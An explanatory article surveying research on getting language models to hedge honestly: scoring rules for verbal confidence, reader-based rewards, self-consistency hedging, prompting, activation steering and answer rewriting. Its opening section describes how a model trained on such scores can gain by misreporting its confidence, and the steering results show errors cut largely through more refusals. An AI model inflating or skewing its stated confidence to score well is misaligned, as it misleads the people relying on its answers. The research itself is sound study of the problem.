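| Report | Average reading | Standard deviation | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
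| "60%" | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| "Likely" | 73% | 10.3 points | 0.268 |
| "Realistic possibility" | 57% | 20.5 points | 0.283 |

People's average reading of "realistic possibility" is closer to 60%, but "likely" scores better because people agree more about what it means. "Likely" scores better whenever the model is more than about 55% sure. A model trained this way with only these two phrases would therefore learn to say "likely" when it is 60% sure, leaving readers 13 points too confident. The rule is still proper for numbers, but it no longer guarantees that the model will choose its words honestly.

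A model can also score better by misreporting its confidence when readers adjust what they are told, as the driver does when she doubles every risk she hears. If readers subtract ten points from every confidence the model states, a model that is 60% sure scores best by saying it is 70% sure.

### Rewarding what readers conclude

Band and colleagues built a training method on this idea. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two steps to write paragraphs that help a reader make accurate forecasts.

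The first step gives the model some ability to express doubt. The model writes many paragraphs in response to the same request, and a stronger model summarizes them in one paragraph, stating its confidence in each claim according to how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the summary would reflect those proportions. Band and colleagues then train the original model to write such summaries directly.

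In the second step, the model writes a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question. A simulated reader, made up of two language models, lists the possible answers in the paragraph and assigns each a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer. The model therefore gets a low reward if it makes the reader confident in a wrong answer, and only a moderate one if it hedges a right answer.

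To test the result, they had people read the paragraphs and forecast the answers, ignoring anything they already knew. Calibration error here is the average gap between the readers' confidence and how often they were right.

| Training | Readers' accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correctness only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First step | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both steps | 60.1% | 0.116 |

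The error of 0.404 matches the share of wrong forecasts in the first row, as one would expect if readers fully believed nearly everything. The second training step improved both accuracy and calibration.

The benefit partly carried over to new subjects. On biomedical questions, with a simulated reader, the error was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the model rewarded only for correctness. That is still a gap of 34 percentage points in a field where overconfidence can hurt people.

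The method also affected how specific the model was. When it wrote biographies, 47% of its claims were correct, compared with 40% for the model rewarded only for correctness. Band and colleagues attribute such gains to claims that are less "precise" but still true. It is honest to be less specific when unsure, but the reader may learn very little. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model hedged about which teams he had worked for, then expressed certainty that he had made "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars.

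Most of the trained model's confidence statements were fairly unambiguous, often percentages. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how to train a model to use "probably" well, and Band and colleagues leave ambiguous hedges to future work. A model following OpenAI's guidelines, which discourage percentages by default, would need those hedges.

### Teaching a model to report its own consistency

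Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train for a match between words and consistency, and don't need to know which answers are right. They create each training example in five steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record an answer.
2. Split the answer into claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim from the share of its other answers that don't contradict it.
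4. Choose a hedge for that level of confidence.
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge.

They did this with ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions. They skipped the second step because at least 98% of the answers made only one claim. They then trained the model on its own hedged answers. The list of hedges draws on the pooled readings published by Vogel and colleagues. The last column shows how often one trained model, OLMo2 13B, used each hedge when answering new questions.

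| Confidence | Hedge | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible | 33.9% |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 20–30% | Unlikely | 3.0% |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
| 40–55% | Possible | 7.2% |
| 55–70% | Likely | 6.4% |
| 70–80% | Quite likely | 3.0% |
| 80–90% | Very likely | 7.5% |
| 90–100% | Certain | 1.8% |

Training raised the model's faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.78, whereas just asking the original model to hedge raised it to 0.58. On two other sets of questions, the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. The share of its responses that contained the correct answer fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

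The model's hedges follow its confidence. It scored 0.78, and a rough calculation from the midpoints of the ranges suggests it would have scored only about 0.63 if it had assigned the same hedges to answers at random. A model could get 0.75 by making every answer sound fifty-fifty, but this one used a wide range of hedges.

The wording of the weakest hedges is a serious flaw, though. Asked who directed a film, the trained model might reply that it is "almost impossible" that a certain person did. A reader will take this as a confident denial, but the model has no idea who the director was and can only report that it would probably name somebody else if asked again. "I don't know, but it might be her" would be more honest. The score doesn't detect the difference because it treats "impossible" as very low confidence in the name. Eikema and colleagues also tried a list that began with "highly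 improbable" instead, and it scored 0.80, so a developer could drop "impossible" without lowering the score.

### Changing the wording without retraining

Many developers build on models they can't retrain, and their simplest option is a better prompt. *MetaFaith* uses a master prompt to make one language model write instructions for another. These instructions direct the second model to assess its confidence and include any doubt in its answer. They improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for hedges 83% of the time.

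*MetaFaith* also tested twelve other prompting strategies, including worked examples and step-by-step instructions, but none helped every model on every set of questions. Two methods designed to align confidence with accuracy lowered faithfulness scores from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 0.10 and 0.29. Scores this low are hard to interpret, because even a model that always chose the worst possible hedge would score 0.25 if its confidence ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Some levels of confidence must therefore have been missing or very rare.

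Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can change its hedging more directly. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model had answered with a lot of doubt and others that it had answered with very little. They averaged the internal activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference to the model's activity made the model express more doubt, and subtracting it made the model express less.

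To use the pattern, they had a model answer the same question repeatedly and measured how much the meaning of its answers varied. If an answer seemed likely to be a confident error, they added the pattern in proportion to the gap between that variation and the doubt the model had expressed. The table gives the averages over three sets of short factual questions. Before the change, nearly all errors were confident.

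| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors afterwards | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average. Ji and colleagues wanted models to hedge instead of refusing, but for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, roughly two thirds of the reduction came from answers that were no longer errors, mostly because the model now refused. On one set of questions, adding a random pattern lowered Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as far as the 19.0% achieved with the real pattern, although the real pattern did much better on the other two sets. The method also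 never removes a needless hedge.

### Rewriting answers with a list of hedges

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and edit its answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. They estimate the confidence behind an answer and correct the estimate using questions with known answers. They then look up hedges that convey the corrected level and have a language model use them to rewrite the answer. The best confidence estimates came from comparing 20 answers to the same question. With these estimates, calibration error fell by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions.

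The rewritten answers matched the target confidence more closely when the editing model had a list of hedges to look up than when it had only the target confidence and chose the words itself. Both approaches preserved the content equally well.

Each entry in the list describes a hedge by the average confidence it conveys and by how much readers agree about it. Recording disagreement is an improvement, because people interpret "realistic possibility" so differently. But the readers here were three small language models, which Yeh and colleagues checked against human scores collected by Tao and colleagues. Tao and colleagues began with 50,000 scores and discarded about three quarters of them, keeping only those within one standard deviation of the typical score for each level of confidence. That makes the averages cleaner, but it removes many of the scores from readers who understood a hedge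 differently, so the remaining scores are of little use for measuring disagreement.

Yeh and colleagues also use "faithfulness" differently from Eikema and colleagues. They base their measure on how much a reader's belief would have to change on learning whether the answer was right, with a larger penalty when readers agree on what the hedge means. This is sensible for describing surprise but would be dangerous as a training target, because a phrase that everyone understood differently would receive almost no penalty. With the Brier score, disagreement among readers adds to the penalty.

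### Keeping hedges honest

The right hedge changes as a model learns. If a training example teaches a model to say "I'm not sure" about a composer's birthplace, and later training teaches it the birthplace, the old example now trains it to express uncertainty it no longer has. Yona, Geva and Matias therefore argue that fixed sets of hedged answers are unsuitable for a changing model. Eikema and colleagues' method can run into this problem, although a developer could regenerate the examples after each major update. For their small models, generating the examples took 15 hours and training took another two and a half. Methods that estimate confidence when the model answers avoid the problem, but those that need repeated sampling use more compute for every answer.

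A model may also hedge by rule of thumb, for example whenever a question mentions someone obscure. This shortcut might score well on ordinary test questions, since models know less about obscure people. To detect it, a developer could teach the model several facts about one obscure person, then ask about those facts and about other facts about them that it hasn't learned. If the model hedges equally on both, it is basing its hedges on how famous the person is rather than on what it knows.

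If users prefer confident answers, a developer who trains a model to hedge and then trains it on raters' choices may undo the earlier training. But the answers people prefer at first glance can be bad for them. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI helper. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. In one version, the helper gave five wrong answers in confident language during the first 20 rounds. Players in that version scored lower than those with a well-calibrated helper, even in later rounds, after the helper's wording had become reliable.

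This suggests collecting ratings after people learn whether an answer was right. A rater who has just lost a point by trusting an answer that said "I'm certain" may judge that phrase differently from one who only finds it reassuring. Band and colleagues' reward has the same advantage, because it depends on the reader's forecast and the true answer, not on whether the reader liked the paragraph.

### Scope and frequency words

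These methods all deal with confidence, and their developers tested them mainly on questions with definite answers. None of the tests checked whether a model chose the right frequency word or kept a claim within the scope of its evidence.

Better hedging alone wouldn't fix those problems. A model that always tells the bus driver that her drug "often causes drowsiness" never contradicts itself, so Eikema and colleagues' procedure would label the claim "certain", and Ji and colleagues' method would probably leave it unchanged. If that method did add doubt, the driver might hear "perhaps it often causes drowsiness", which still overstates the rate.

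A list like Yeh and colleagues' would be easier to adapt. It could link "rarely", "sometimes" and "often" to the proportions that readers infer from them, and the editing model could choose the word whose proportion is closest to the one in the evidence. The developer would have to supply the proportion in the evidence, because a measure of the model's confidence doesn't provide it.

A developer could prompt a model to check which people a study covered. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made most models generalize more, so the developer should test the instruction before relying on it.

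Band and colleagues' reward seems the most promising for scope, because it would need new questions rather than a new theory. Take a study which found that a drug may have lowered blood pressure in men over 60. After reading a model's summary, a simulated reader could answer "Did the study include women?" If the summary leaves out who took part, the reader can only guess and gives the right answer, "no", a probability of 50%. If the summary mentions men over 60, the reader might give it 95%. The rewards would be

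$$\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69 \qquad \ln 0.95 \approx -0.05$$

so the model would learn to keep the limit. Questions about what share of patients benefited would similarly reward a well-chosen "sometimes".

A developer would need to check the simulated reader carefully. If it interpreted generics more broadly than people do, as ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did, it would train the model to add qualifications that people don't need. The developer would need to choose the questions just as carefully. If they covered every detail of a study, the model would learn to reproduce the whole methods section, so they would have to focus on details that could change a reader's decision, such as whether the study included anyone like her.
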